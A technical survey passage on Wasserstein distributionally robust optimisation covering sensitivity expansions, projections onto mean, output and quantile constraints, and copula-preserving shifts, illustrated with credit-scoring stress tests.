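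Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, credits Bartl and colleagues with a second-order upper bound that rests on a similar limit on the second derivatives, and replaces it with an exact second-order term. For the average output of a fixed model under $W_2$, the expansion becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f]+r\,G+\frac{r^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[T\cdot(\nabla^2 f)\,T\big]+o(r^2),\qquad T=\frac{\nabla f}{G},$$

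where $\nabla^2 f$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The new term measures how the output curves along the path that each point takes in the first-order shift. If it curves upward, the worst case is higher than the straight-line estimate, and if it curves downward, lower. The direction of the shift needs no correction at this order, which keeps the formula short.

The assumptions are demanding. The reference distribution must have no atoms (single inputs with positive probability), so a test sample can't be used directly as the reference. The gradient must be bounded away from zero. The loss must also satisfy a curvature condition, which Sauldubois shows holds when $f$ is strongly concave where the data lie. If $f$ is concave everywhere, $M=0$ and the first-order formula is already an upper bound, so the second-order term tightens a bound that already holds. Convex losses such as squared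 error don't satisfy the curvature condition, although the formula is exact in the regression example.

Sauldubois tested the expansions on a quantity whose worst case a neural network could approximate directly. The first-order estimate was far from that value once the radius passed 0.25, in the units of the test, while the second-order estimate stayed close. The network's search was also much faster, averaged over 25 runs, when it started from the second-order shift instead of a random one. This speedup may be the more useful finding, since a good starting point helps any search for harmful shifts, whether or not the theorem's assumptions hold. Sauldubois gives a method for deriving terms of any order but finds the third-order expression already too complicated to be of much use.

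## What is proved about the nearest distribution that meets a constraint

Finding the distribution nearest the reference that meets a condition, such as an average debt-to-income ratio of 40, takes much the same mathematics as finding the worst case. In both, the search over distributions reduces to a search over a multiplier, with a separate small optimization problem for each data point.

### The projection theorem

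Let $\Phi$ be a function of the input, such as an applicant's debt ratio, and let $t$ be the average that $\Phi$ should have after the shift. Monteiro and Loubes solve

$$\min_Q\ W_2^2(P,Q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[\Phi(X)]=t.$$

For any number $\lambda$, let $T_\lambda(x)$ be the input $y$ that minimises $\|y-x\|^2-\lambda\Phi(y)$. The squared distance penalises movement, and a positive $\lambda$ favours inputs with a high $\Phi$. The theorem is that if $\mathbb{E}_P[\Phi(T_\lambda(X))]=t$, then the push-forward of $P$ under $T_\lambda$ is a distribution nearest to $P$ among those that meet the condition. With several conditions, $\Phi$ and $\lambda$ become vectors and $\lambda\Phi$ becomes their inner product.

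A direct proof is short. Since $T_\lambda(x)$ is a minimiser, every pair $x,y$ satisfies

$$\|y-x\|^2-\lambda\Phi(y)\ \ge\ \|T_\lambda(x)-x\|^2-\lambda\Phi(T_\lambda(x)).$$

Take any $Q$ that meets the condition and average both sides over the cheapest coupling of $P$ and $Q$. The average of $\Phi$ is $t$ on both sides, so those terms cancel, leaving

$$W_2^2(P,Q)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_P\|T_\lambda(X)-X\|^2.$$

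The right side is the transport cost of applying $T_\lambda$ to $P$, so no distribution that meets the condition is nearer to $P$ than the push-forward.

Monteiro and Loubes take a longer route, which is meant to give the converse as well. Any mixture of two distributions that meet the condition also meets it, and the squared distance is convex under mixing, so they can use Lagrange multipliers. A distribution $Q$ is then optimal exactly when, for some $\lambda$, the function $\lambda\Phi$ is a subgradient (a generalised slope) of the squared distance at $Q$. These subgradients are the Kantorovich potentials, the functions $\varphi$ for which

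$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi]+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\inf_y\big(\|y-X\|^2-\varphi(y)\big)\Big]=W_2^2(P,Q).$$

For any other $\varphi$ the left side is smaller. If $\varphi=\lambda\Phi$ and $Q$ is the push-forward of $P$ under $T_\lambda$, the left side equals the average squared distance that $T_\lambda$ moves a point. This average is at least $W_2^2(P,Q)$, so the two sides are equal.

When $T_\lambda(x)$ has ties, the nearest distribution may not be a push-forward. Suppose every applicant has a ratio of 40, the model's refusal score climbs from 0 at a ratio of 44 to 1 at 45, and the constraint is an average score of one half. Moving everyone to 44.5 meets the constraint at a distance of 4.5. Moving only half of the weight to 45 also meets it, at a distance of $\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot25}\approx3.5$. This is the nearest distribution, but it is not a push-forward, because a map sends all the weight at 40 to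 one place. *{Euclidean, Metric, and Wasserstein} Gradient Flows* (2016) gives the same reason for working with couplings instead of maps. Monteiro and Loubes note that $\|y-x\|^2-\lambda\Phi(y)$ has a unique minimiser if it is strongly convex in $y$. Without uniqueness, the optimal coupling still sends each $x$ only to minimisers, but it may split the weight among them.

The dual gives the distance itself:

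$$\min_Q W_2^2(P,Q)=\max_{\lambda}\Big\{\lambda t+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\inf_y\big(\|y-X\|^2-\lambda\Phi(y)\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The unknown $\lambda$ has one entry per condition, however many features the data have. As with the worst case, a badly chosen $\lambda$ still gives a valid bound, here a lower bound on the squared distance. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen, 2021) derives this dual and the worst-case dual from the fact that both problems are linear programs over couplings.

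The target $t$ must lie strictly between the lowest and highest possible values of $\Phi$. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016), which contains an earlier version of the dual, in effect requires this. If the target is an average squared norm of zero, for example, only the distribution with all its weight at the origin qualifies, and $T_\lambda$ reaches it only in the limit as $\lambda$ goes to minus infinity. Monteiro and Loubes consider it unnecessary to check this condition when the constraints are linear. For their inequality version they do check it, but they use a point mass whose total weight need not be 1, so it may not be a probability distribution. Neither gap matters for a target well inside the range.

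The inequality version requires the average of $\Phi$ to be *at least* $t$. The map is the same, but $\lambda$ can't be negative, and it must be zero unless the average equals $t$. If the reference distribution already meets the condition, the projection leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the solution is the same as in the equality version.

### Projecting a sample instead of the population

The bank has only a sample of last year's applicants, so it projects the sample and hopes the result resembles the projected population. Monteiro and Loubes prove that it does as the sample size tends to infinity. On a bounded domain, any sequence of projected samples has a convergent subsequence. The smallest distance varies continuously with the reference distribution, so the subsequence's limit must be a nearest distribution for the population. If the population has several nearest distributions, the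 projected samples may keep switching between them as the sample grows.

The theorem gives no rate. For a single feature, *Shape-constrained density estimation with Wasserstein projection* (2026) has a sharper result. It applies to closed sets of distributions in which averaging the quantile functions of two members gives another member. Projection onto such a set never increases a distance, so the error in the projected sample is at most the error in the original one:

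$$W_2(\text{projected sample},\text{projected population})\le W_2(\text{sample},\text{population}).$$

In one dimension, $W_2$ is the root-mean-square distance between quantile functions, so projecting two distributions onto a constraint set never moves them farther apart if the quantile functions that meet the constraint form a closed convex set. Fixing the mean gives such a set, but fixing the mean square does not, because the average of two different quantile functions with the same mean square has a smaller mean square.

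If the distributions converge, the average of a bounded continuous score converges too, but an approval rate may not. When the projected population has weight exactly at the cutoff, the projected samples can put that weight on either side, no matter how large the samples are.

Sampling noise also creates small distances when there is no shift. Suppose debt ratios have a population mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 15 points. A sample of 10,000 will have a slightly different mean, so it will be a positive distance from its projection onto "mean equal to 30". By the limit theorem that Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen present, this distance shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Here it exceeds $1.96\times15/\sqrt{10{,}000}\approx0.29$ points about one time in twenty, so a measured distance of 0.2 points would be no evidence that the mean had changed.

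### Closed forms

If the constraint requires the first feature to have mean $t$, then $\Phi(y)=y_1$. Setting the derivative of $\|y-x\|^2-\lambda y_1$ with respect to $y$ to zero gives $y_1=x_1+\lambda/2$ and leaves the other features unchanged. If the first feature has mean $m$ under the reference distribution, its new mean is $m+\lambda/2$, so $\lambda/2=t-m$. The first feature of every point therefore shifts by $t-m$.

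The distance equals the change in the mean. The dual gives the same result, since the maximum of $\lambda(t-m)-\lambda^2/4$ over $\lambda$ is $(t-m)^2$, the squared distance. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference* obtains the same distance for one feature under every $W_p$ with finite $p$. If the means of two features must change by 3 and 4 units, each feature shifts by its own amount and the $W_2$ distance is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$.

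A translation preserves every variance and correlation, which sounds reassuring, but it changes who has which debts. If everyone's ratio rises by 10 points, the applicants at 40 now have the incomes and credit histories of people who used to be at 30. The choice of ground metric is responsible for this. Under Euclidean distance, moving a second feature only adds to the cost, so it stays put. Suppose the analyst uses the Mahalanobis distance instead, which rescales differences by the inverse covariance matrix and so makes it cheap to move along the data's main directions. The minimiser then shifts feature $j$ by

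$$(t-m)\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X_1,X_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(X_1)},$$

which is the change a linear regression on the first feature would predict. If applicants with 10 points more debt have on average one more late payment, the whole population gets one more late payment too. This may be a more believable recession, and it can have quite a different effect on the model.

When the constraint is on the average squared norm, the nearest distribution is a rescaled copy of the data. With $\Phi(y)=\|y\|^2$, the minimiser is $y=x/(1-\lambda)$, which is unique whenever $\lambda<1$. Monteiro and Loubes assume $\lambda<0$, which covers only shrinking. If the average squared norm is 4 and the target is 9, every point moves to 1.5 times its original distance from the origin, and the $W_2$ distance is $\sqrt9-\sqrt4=1$.

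The nearest distribution with a given mean and variance is the original distribution, shifted and rescaled. *Constrained deepest descent in the 2-Wasserstein metric* describes the set of all densities with that mean and variance as part of a sphere, in Wasserstein distance, centered on the distribution that puts all its weight at the mean.

| Condition | New position of input $x$ | $W_2$ distance |
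|---|---|---|
| Mean of feature 1 changes from $m$ to $t$ | $x_1+(t-m)$, other features unchanged | $\lvert t-m\rvert$ |
| Average brightness of $d$-pixel images changes from $m$ to $t$ | every pixel $+\,(t-m)$ | $\sqrt d\,\lvert t-m\rvert$ |
| Average squared norm changes from $s$ to $t$ | $x\sqrt{t/s}$ | $\lvert\sqrt t-\sqrt s\rvert$ |
| Mean and standard deviation of one feature change from $m,\sigma$ to $m',\sigma'$ | $m'+(\sigma'/\sigma)(x-m)$ | $\sqrt{(m'-m)^2+(\sigma'-\sigma)^2}$ |

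The distances are hard to compare across kinds of data. Brightening $28\times28$ images by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves them a distance of $28\times0.1=2.8$, although no pixel changes by more than 0.1.

Monteiro and Loubes also solve for the average product of two features, $\Phi(y)=y_1y_2$, which an analyst can use to stress-test the dependence between them. The map is linear and stretches the data along one diagonal and squeezes them along the other. For two uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1, $\lambda=0.4$ divides the coordinate along the first diagonal by 0.8 and the one along the second by 1.2. The average product rises from 0 to 0.43, at a distance of 0.30. Both variances also rise, to 1.13, so the correlation is only 0.38. To change only the correlation, an analyst has to add conditions that hold the variances fixed.

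### When the shift leaves the domain

Monteiro and Loubes assume that the data lie in a bounded region, but they minimise over all of space when they compute $T_\lambda$, so a translation can move points outside the region. For images, they clip pixel values, setting those below the allowed range to its minimum and those above it to its maximum.

An image with two pixels, at 0 and 0.6, has an average brightness of 0.3. Subtracting 0.1 from each pixel lowers the average to 0.2, but the first pixel becomes $-0.1$. Clipping that pixel to 0 raises the average to 0.25, so half of the intended change is lost. Photographs of clothes on a black background have many pixels at zero, so darkening them this way causes the same problem.

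Minimising over the allowed range from the start fixes this. It gives the same formula, translate and then clip, but with a multiplier that accounts for the clipping. For the two pixels, the correct offset is $-0.2$, which gives 0 and 0.4. The clipped images are therefore still an exact projection, but onto their actual average brightness rather than the intended one. An analyst who plots the results against the actual brightness doesn't need to correct them.

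When a variable is a count, several distributions can be equally near. Suppose the bank wants to raise the average number of past defaults by one half. Defaults are whole numbers, so the smallest change is to give one more default to half of the applicants, at a distance of $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$ instead of the 0.5 that would be possible with fractional counts. The distance is the same whichever half is chosen. If the extra defaults go to people with none, many may lose their approval, while if they go to people whom the model already refuses, approvals may not change. Reporting a single projected population would be misleading, because the condition and the distance don't determine the effect on the model.

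### A condition on the model's own output

The analyst can also set $\Phi=f$, the model's output, and look for the smallest shift that brings the average output to a given level. For a linear model with weights $w$, every point moves in the direction of $w$, and raising the average by $\Delta$ requires a shift of distance $\Delta/\|w\|$.

For other models there is usually no formula, and Monteiro and Loubes propose gradient descent. Starting from $y_0=x$, each step is

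$$y_{k+1}=y_k-\eta\,\big[\,2(y_k-x)-\lambda\nabla f(y_k)\,\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The term $2(y_k-x)$ pulls the point back towards its starting place, and $\lambda\nabla f(y_k)$ pushes it towards a higher output. An outer search adjusts $\lambda$ until the average output over all the moved points is $t$. For a neural network, backpropagation supplies the gradient. Monteiro and Loubes suggest approximating it with gradients stored during training, but the gradient needed here is with respect to the input and changes as the point moves, so an exact method has to recompute it at every step.

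The method is reliable if the model's output doesn't curve too much. Suppose the slope of $f$ along any line changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. When $|\lambda|M<2$, the function being minimised is strongly convex, so it has one minimum, and gradient descent with small enough steps will find it. A logistic model with weights 0.3 and $-0.4$ on standardised features has $M\approx0.024$, so the multiplier can be as large as about 83. A multiplier that large can move a point by as much as five standard deviations, far more than most analysts would want. With a neural network, gradient descent may stop at a local minimum. The resulting data set can still meet the constraint, but a nearer one may also meet it.

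The constraint can also be a fairness condition. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen describe a test of whether a logistic classifier gives two groups the same average score among people whose true label is positive. The test measures the distance from the sample to the nearest distribution on which the classifier is fair, keeping everyone's group and label fixed. If the classifier is fair on the population, the squared distance times the sample size $n$ approaches a scaled chi-square distribution as $n$ grows, and a much larger value is evidence of unfairness. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) extends the idea to regression and also considers moving the data only part of the way to the nearest fair distribution. For a linear model and a criterion of equal average predictions, moving every point a quarter of the way to its projected position removes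 a quarter of the disparity.

### Bringing an outside distribution back into the ball

Partial moves can also bring data back into the ball after a step of a search algorithm has carried it outside. Let $Q$ be the outside distribution, at distance $D$ from $P$, and let the radius be $r<D$. Stopping every move in an optimal coupling from $P$ to $Q$ after the fraction $s=r/D$ of its length gives a distribution $Q_s$, in which weight going from $x$ to $y$ ends at $(1-s)x+sy$. For finite samples, *Private Wasserstein Distance* (2024) writes $Q_s$ as a sum of point masses at these intermediate positions, each with the weight that the coupling moves between the two endpoints.

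No distribution in the ball is nearer to $Q$. Each shortened move is $s$ times the original, so $W_2(P,Q_s)\le sD=r$, and $Q_s$ is in the ball. The rest of each move is $1-s$ times the original, so $W_2(Q_s,Q)\le(1-s)D=D-r$. Now let $R$ be any distribution in the ball. By the triangle inequality,

$$D=W_2(P,Q)\le W_2(P,R)+W_2(R,Q)\le r+W_2(R,Q),$$

and therefore $W_2(R,Q)\ge D-r$. The distribution $Q_s$ achieves this minimum. The argument works for every $W_p$.

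Suppose the reference distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outside distribution is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 5. The distance is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, and the optimal map sends $x$ to $3+5x$. For a radius of 1, each point goes a fifth of the way:

$$0.8x+0.2(3+5x)=0.6+1.8x.$$

The projected distribution is normal with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 1.8. It lies at distance $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.8^2}=1$ from the reference and $\sqrt{2.4^2+3.2^2}=4$ from the outside distribution, and these distances add up to 5.

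This is different from mixing the populations, as *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) points out. A population drawn 80 per cent from the reference distribution and 20 per cent from the outside one also has a mean of 0.6, but its standard deviation is 2.7. It is at least 1.79 from the reference, well outside the ball.

Finding the optimal coupling for thousands of images takes a lot of computation, so Bai and colleagues instead pair each image with its own altered version. The distance under this pairing is never less than the Wasserstein distance, so the shortened moves always end inside the ball, and any damage they do is possible within it. But the result may not be the nearest distribution. For example, if two applicants at 20 and 40 swap places, the population hasn't changed and the true distance is zero. Pairing each applicant with their own new value gives a distance of 20, and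 shortening the moves to fit a radius of 10 would put both at 30. The pairing is optimal when every image moves by less than half the distance between the two closest originals.

The repair also needs a domain without gaps, because it may move a point part of the way between two values. For example, moving an applicant a fifth of the way from no defaults to one default would give 0.2 defaults, which is impossible. Auricchio and colleagues note that such intermediate points generally don't exist on a grid.

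### From the nearest failure to a bound

Projecting $P$ onto a set of distributions defined by the model's average output can yield a bound on that output. Let $D(t)$ be the smallest distance from $P$ to any distribution whose average output is at least $t$. Then every distribution closer to $P$ than $D(t)$ has an average output below $t$, because any distribution that reaches $t$ is at least $D(t)$ away by definition.

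Conversely, if the worst-case average at radius $r$ is below $t$, then no distribution in the ball reaches $t$, so the distance to the nearest distribution that does satisfies $D(t)\ge r$. The analyst can therefore fix either the radius or the worst-case average and compute the other. Apart from flat stretches and jumps, the two curves are inverses.

The duals are also the same inequality in two forms. For any $\lambda>0$, the projection dual gives

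$$W_2^2(P,Q)\ \ge\ \lambda t-\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_y\big(\lambda f(y)-\|y-X\|^2\big)\Big]$$

for every $Q$ whose average output is at least $t$. Dividing by $\lambda$ and rearranging gives

$$t\ \le\ \frac{W_2^2(P,Q)}{\lambda}+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_y\Big(f(y)-\frac{\|y-X\|^2}{\lambda}\Big)\Big],$$

which is the earlier upper bound on the worst case with a multiplier of $1/\lambda$. A certificate for one problem is a certificate for the other.

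The model approves all ten applicants in the worst-case calculation, who lie between 0.1 and 3 from the boundary. The smallest shift that turns half of them into refusals moves the four nearest, which adds 0.039 to the mean squared distance moved, and one applicant at distance 1, which adds another 0.1. The size of this shift is $\sqrt{0.139}\approx0.373$, so the model still approves more than half under any smaller shift.

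Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, compare models using this kind of distance, defined as the smallest perturbation that raises the average loss to a chosen threshold. They prove strong duality when the domain is bounded, the loss is upper semicontinuous, the transport cost is continuous, and the threshold is below the largest possible loss. Their perturbations can both move and reweight the data, with a separate penalty for each. If the penalty on reweighting is infinite, the data can only be moved. If it is finite, the distance is no longer a Wasserstein distance, and the bound applies to a different neighbourhood of $P$.

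As with the worst case, any error from an incomplete search makes the model look more robust than it is, here because the distance found is too large. If the search overestimated every applicant's distance to the boundary by 20 per cent, the result would be 0.447 instead of 0.373, and the bank would believe that shifts of 0.4 were harmless to the majority of approvals when they are not. Certifying a radius therefore requires a proven *lower* bound on the distance, for example from the dual.

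### Why a feature scenario underestimates the worst case

Projecting onto a constraint on the inputs gives no such guarantee. For example, suppose the model's output is $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$ and the constraint raises the mean of $x_1$ by 0.5. The nearest distribution shifts every point by 0.5 along $x_1$, which puts it at a $W_2$ distance of 0.5 from the original and raises the average output by 1.0.

The worst case at the same radius is larger. The formula for linear models gives $0.5\times\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\approx1.118$. This is reached when every point moves 0.447 along $x_1$ and 0.224 along $x_2$, which raises the output by $2\times0.447+0.224\approx1.118$. Moving slightly less along $x_1$ allows enough movement along $x_2$ to increase the total change in output.

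The projected distribution is in the ball, so its average can't exceed the worst-case average over the ball. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) uses the same reasoning to get lower bounds on the worst case, by replacing the ball with a smaller set that is easier to search. *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations* (2026) studies how far the worst case falls when perturbations must stay within a chosen subspace, and calls this gap the excluded risk. In this example the excluded risk is 0.118.

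The shortfall is about a tenth here, but it grows with the number of features. If a linear model gives 100 features equal weight, shifting one of them has only a tenth of the effect of the worst shift of the same size. For a linear model, an analyst can find the exact worst case by running every one-feature scenario at the same distance, squaring the resulting changes in the average, and taking the square root of their sum. In the example, shifting $x_1$ alone by 0.5 changes the average by 1.0 and shifting $x_2$ alone changes it by 0.5, so the worst case is $\sqrt{1.0^2+0.5^2}\approx1.118$. *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) uses a stronger fact about linear outputs, which covers the output's whole distribution and not only its average. As the input distribution ranges over a Wasserstein ball, the output distribution ranges over a one-dimensional Wasserstein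 ball with a rescaled radius, here 1.118.

The remedy fails for models with interactions. Suppose the output is the product $x_1x_2$ of two uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1. Shifting either feature by any constant leaves the average output at 0, so the model would look perfectly stable in every one-feature scenario. But the stretch along the diagonal described above raises the average to 0.43 at a distance of only 0.30.

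A scenario also leaves out other populations that meet the same condition. In the linear example, if the mean of $x_1$ rises by 0.5 and the mean of $x_2$ falls by 1, the average output doesn't change. An analyst who is confident about the first feature but not the second can look for the worst case among distributions that meet the condition *and* lie within a given radius. At a radius of 0.6, the required shift in $x_1$ uses $0.5^2=0.25$ of the squared radius, $0.6^2=0.36$. The rest allows the mean of $x_2$ to rise by $\sqrt{0.11}\approx0.33$, so the average output can rise by up to 1.33, compared with 1.0 under the projection alone. This bound holds for every population within the radius whose mean $x_1$ has risen by exactly 0.5.

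## Projections that move quantiles

Projecting onto a condition on a feature's mean moves every point by the same amount, as in the closed form from Monteiro and Loubes. Many scenarios concern quantiles instead. The earlier wage example lowers a median, and a supervisor may ask about the loss that a portfolio exceeds on one day in a hundred. Il Idrissi and colleagues project directly onto conditions on quantiles.

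### Why quantiles

One reason to move quantiles is that experts and regulators already use them. Il Idrissi and colleagues point to the European Banking Authority, whose EU-wide stress tests required banks to vary percentiles of daily value-at-risk (a quantile of the loss distribution). Quantiles are also useful for making decisions. If underestimating a flood costs nine times as much per metre as overestimating it, the single forecast of the water level with the lowest expected cost is its 90 per cent quantile.

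Il Idrissi and colleagues also argue that quantiles always exist, while a heavy-tailed distribution may have no mean. This advantage is limited in their method, which uses $W_2$ and so assumes that every feature has a finite variance, and therefore a mean. A more practical advantage is that any list of quantile conditions can be satisfied as long as the values increase with the levels. Conditions on moments can conflict. For example, no distribution has a mean of 40 and a mean square of 1,500.

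A sample may have more than one quantile at a given level. If half the applicants have a debt ratio of 20 and half have 40, every number from 20 to 40 is a median. The condition must therefore require a chosen value $b$ to be *one of* the quantiles at level $\alpha$, meaning that at most a share $\alpha$ of the weight lies below $b$ and at least a share $\alpha$ lies at or below it.

Il Idrissi and colleagues build two kinds of scenario from such conditions. A *quantile shift* moves one quantile within a range that the analyst chooses. An intensity $\theta$ between -1 and 1 sets the size and direction of the move, and 0 means no change. If the median ratio is 30 and can range from 25 to 40, then $\theta=0.5$ moves it to 35. A *domain dilatation* widens or narrows a feature's whole range around its midpoint by moving the quantiles at levels 0 and 1. Doubling the width of the riverbed coefficient's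 range gives the range of 5 to 65 in the earlier example, and halving it gives 27.5 to 42.5.

### The exact solution

Write $q_P(u)$ for the quantile function of one feature under the reference distribution. In one dimension,

$$W_2^2(P,Q)=\int_0^1\big(q_Q(u)-q_P(u)\big)^2\,du,$$

so finding the nearest distribution means finding the increasing function closest to $q_P$ in least squares, subject to the conditions. Requiring $b$ to be a quantile at level $\alpha$ means that $q_Q$ is at most $b$ below that level and at least $b$ above it. The integral is smallest if $q_Q(u)$ takes the nearest allowed value at each $u$ separately:

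$$q_Q(u)=\begin{cases}\min\big(q_P(u),\,b\big) & u\le\alpha,\\ \max\big(q_P(u),\,b\big) & u>\alpha.\end{cases}$$

This function never decreases, so it is a valid quantile function and solves the problem. With several conditions, the solution between two neighbouring levels is $q_P$ clipped to lie between the two required values. Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that this solution is unique. The allowed quantile functions form a closed convex set, so the earlier error bound for projected samples applies when the target values are fixed.

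Take a uniform distribution on 0 to 1, for which $q_P(u)=u$, and lower its median from 0.5 to 0.4. Everything between 0.4 and 0.5 moves to 0.4, and everything else stays where it is. The result has an atom of mass 0.1 at 0.4, and

$$W_2=\sqrt{\int_{0.4}^{0.5}(u-0.4)^2\,du}=\sqrt{\frac{0.1^3}{3}}\approx0.018.$$

Translating the whole distribution down by 0.1 also gives a median of 0.4, but it moves the distribution a distance of 0.1, more than five times as far as the projection does. The translation lowers the mean by 0.1, while the projection lowers it by 0.005.

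The projection makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition, which may not be the change the forecaster expects. In the wage scenario, everyone earning between the new median of $1,800 and the old one of $2,000 drops to exactly $1,800, and all other wages stay the same. An economist who expects wages to fall at every level needs to set conditions on other quantiles as well as the median.

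The difference also affects a model's output. In the earlier example, debt ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 50, and the model refuses applicants at 45 or above. If the median rises from 25 to 30, the projection moves applicants between 25 and 30 up to 30. Refusals stay at 10 per cent, so the quantile scenario alone would make the model look completely stable. A translation by 5 points raises refusals to 20 per cent. Moving everyone between 40 and 45 up to 45 also raises refusals to 20 per cent, and the resulting distribution is the same distance from the reference as the projection, about 0.91 points.

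Pesenti (2021), in *Reverse Sensitivity Analysis for Risk Modelling*, derives the same clipped solution for stresses on value-at-risk, usually applied to a model's output instead of its inputs. Pesenti defines value-at-risk as the smallest quantile at the given level, so an upward stress has no solution. For example, to raise the median of the uniform distribution on [0, 1] to 0.6, clipping moves the values between 0.5 and 0.6 up to 0.6. Half the weight still lies at or below 0.5, so the smallest median is still 0.5. Moving slightly more weight to 0.6 raises the smallest median to 0.6, but moving even less extra weight would always give a closer distribution, so no distribution is nearest. The looser condition, which requires only that 0.6 be one of the medians, avoids this problem.

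An analyst can also stress the average of a tail instead of its edge. Pesenti shows that the nearest distribution with a higher expected shortfall (the average of, say, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes) shifts each of those outcomes by the same amount. Raising that average by 10 units adds 10 to each of the worst 5 per cent, which puts the new distribution at a distance of $10\sqrt{0.05}\approx2.2$ from the original. The shift leaves a gap at the edge of the tail but doesn't concentrate probability on a single value.

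### Smoothing out the gap and the atom

When the projection lowers the median of the uniform distribution to 0.4, it leaves no weight between 0.4 and 0.5. Il Idrissi and colleagues regard this gap as a serious defect, because a robustness study should try the model on unusual inputs, and the projection removes a whole interval of inputs from the test. The gap comes from a jump in the quantile function, and the atom at 0.4 comes from a flat stretch of that function.

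Their remedy is to allow only continuous quantile functions made of polynomial pieces. The pieces meet at the constrained levels, where their values are fixed, and none of them may decrease. The lowest and highest values must also be fixed and finite. Each piece is then a separate problem. If a piece on $[t_0,t_1]$ has coefficients $s=(s_0,\dots,s_p)$, its squared distance from $q_P$ is, up to a constant,

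$$s^\top M s-2\,s^\top r,\qquad M_{ij}=\int_{t_0}^{t_1}u^{i+j}\,du,\qquad r_i=\int_{t_0}^{t_1}u^i\,q_P(u)\,du,$$

with indices running from 0 to $p$. This is a convex quadratic function with a single minimum.

The hard part is the requirement that the polynomial never decrease, since its derivative has to be nonnegative at infinitely many points. A sum of squares can never be negative, so a solver can build the derivative out of such sums. This excludes nothing. Every polynomial of odd degree that is nonnegative on $[t_0,t_1]$ has the form

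$$(u-t_0)\,Z(u)+(t_1-u)\,W(u),$$

where $Z$ and $W$ are sums of squares, and a similar formula covers even degrees. For example, $1.3-2u$ equals $0.6u+2.6(0.5-u)$, which makes it plain that it is nonnegative between 0 and 0.5. The coefficients of a sum of squares come from a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Such matrices form a convex set, so the whole problem stays convex.

The algorithm computes $M$ and $r$ for each interval, passes the problem to a standard convex solver and joins the pieces. It can process the intervals in parallel. Il Idrissi and colleagues timed single pieces with degrees from 2 to 50, repeating the experiment 150 times. The average time grew roughly in proportion to the degree, and the times became more variable. In their limited testing, degrees of 7 or less were often enough for a good fit.

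For the uniform distribution the first two degrees can be worked out by hand, keeping the range at 0 to 1:

| Way of lowering the median to 0.4 | Effect on the distribution | $W_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact projection | atom of 0.1 at 0.4, nothing between 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Quadratic pieces | density 3.3 just below 0.4 and 0.6 just above | 0.035 |
| Straight-line pieces | density 1.25 below 0.4 and 0.83 above | 0.058 |
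| Translation | every value falls by 0.1 | 0.100 |

The straight-line version is also the distribution that reweighting by relative entropy would give. As a side effect, the quadratic version raises values below 0.3 and above 0.7 by up to 0.02, so a scenario described as a fall in the median raises 60 per cent of the values. An analyst can limit this by holding other quantiles at their original values.

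Raising the polynomial degree brings the smoothed solution closer to the exact one, so the pile-up below 0.4 gets steeper and the region above it gets emptier. The degree is therefore part of the scenario as well as a numerical setting. This is clearest when a range is widened. No distribution is nearest among those whose range is exactly 5 to 65, because an arbitrarily small weight at each end is enough to produce that range. The degree determines how much weight lies outside the old range, and with a high enough degree it is almost none. Narrowing a range, by contrast, has an exact solution, which moves everything outside the new limits to the nearer limit. Il Idrissi and colleagues chose degrees by inspecting the fits and checking that higher ones changed little, and they list a better rule as future work.

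Pesenti describes another way of smoothing, which penalises differences between neighbouring quantiles and adjusts the multipliers so that the conditions still hold.

### Several features at once

The bank's applicants have incomes and credit histories as well as debt ratios, and changing one column of the table could scramble its relation to the others. Il Idrissi and colleagues prevent this by keeping everyone's rank. For each feature $j$, the new value is

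$$T_j(x_j)=q_{Q_j}\big(F_{P_j}(x_j)\big),$$

where $F_{P_j}(x_j)$ is the share of the reference distribution at or below $x_j$. An applicant whose debt ratio was higher than 30 per cent of the others gets the value at the same position in the new distribution.

The joint distribution of these ranks, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1, is the copula. It describes how the features depend on each other, apart from their individual distributions. If each new quantile function is strictly increasing, the map preserves the copula and every rank correlation. The exact projection's quantile function isn't strictly increasing, because its atom turns different ranks into ties. The smoothed version is strictly increasing, because a nondecreasing polynomial that ends higher than it starts can't be flat over any interval. Il Idrissi and colleagues dropped the requirement of strict increase to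 guarantee that a solution exists, but these polynomials meet it anyway.

The distance is also easy to compute. Alfonsi and Jourdain (2013), in *A remark on the optimal transport between two probability measures sharing the same copula*, prove that for two such distributions with $d$ features

$$W_2^2(P,Q)=\sum_{j=1}^d W_2^2(P_j,Q_j).$$

The squared straight-line distance between two applicants is the sum of their squared differences in each feature. The average squared distance under any coupling of the two populations is therefore at least the sum of the smallest average squared differences possible for each feature separately. Matching each applicant with their own new version pairs equal ranks in every feature, so it attains all these minima at once.

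The lower bound in this argument holds for every $Q$, whatever its copula. So when the conditions concern each feature separately, changing the dependence between features cannot reduce the distance. The analyst can therefore keep the copula and solve one small problem per feature.

All this assumes that the cost is a sum over features. Alfonsi and Jourdain show that matching equal ranks does not always minimize other costs, such as $W_1$ with straight-line distance. Under the Mahalanobis distance, which moves correlated features together, ranks could change.

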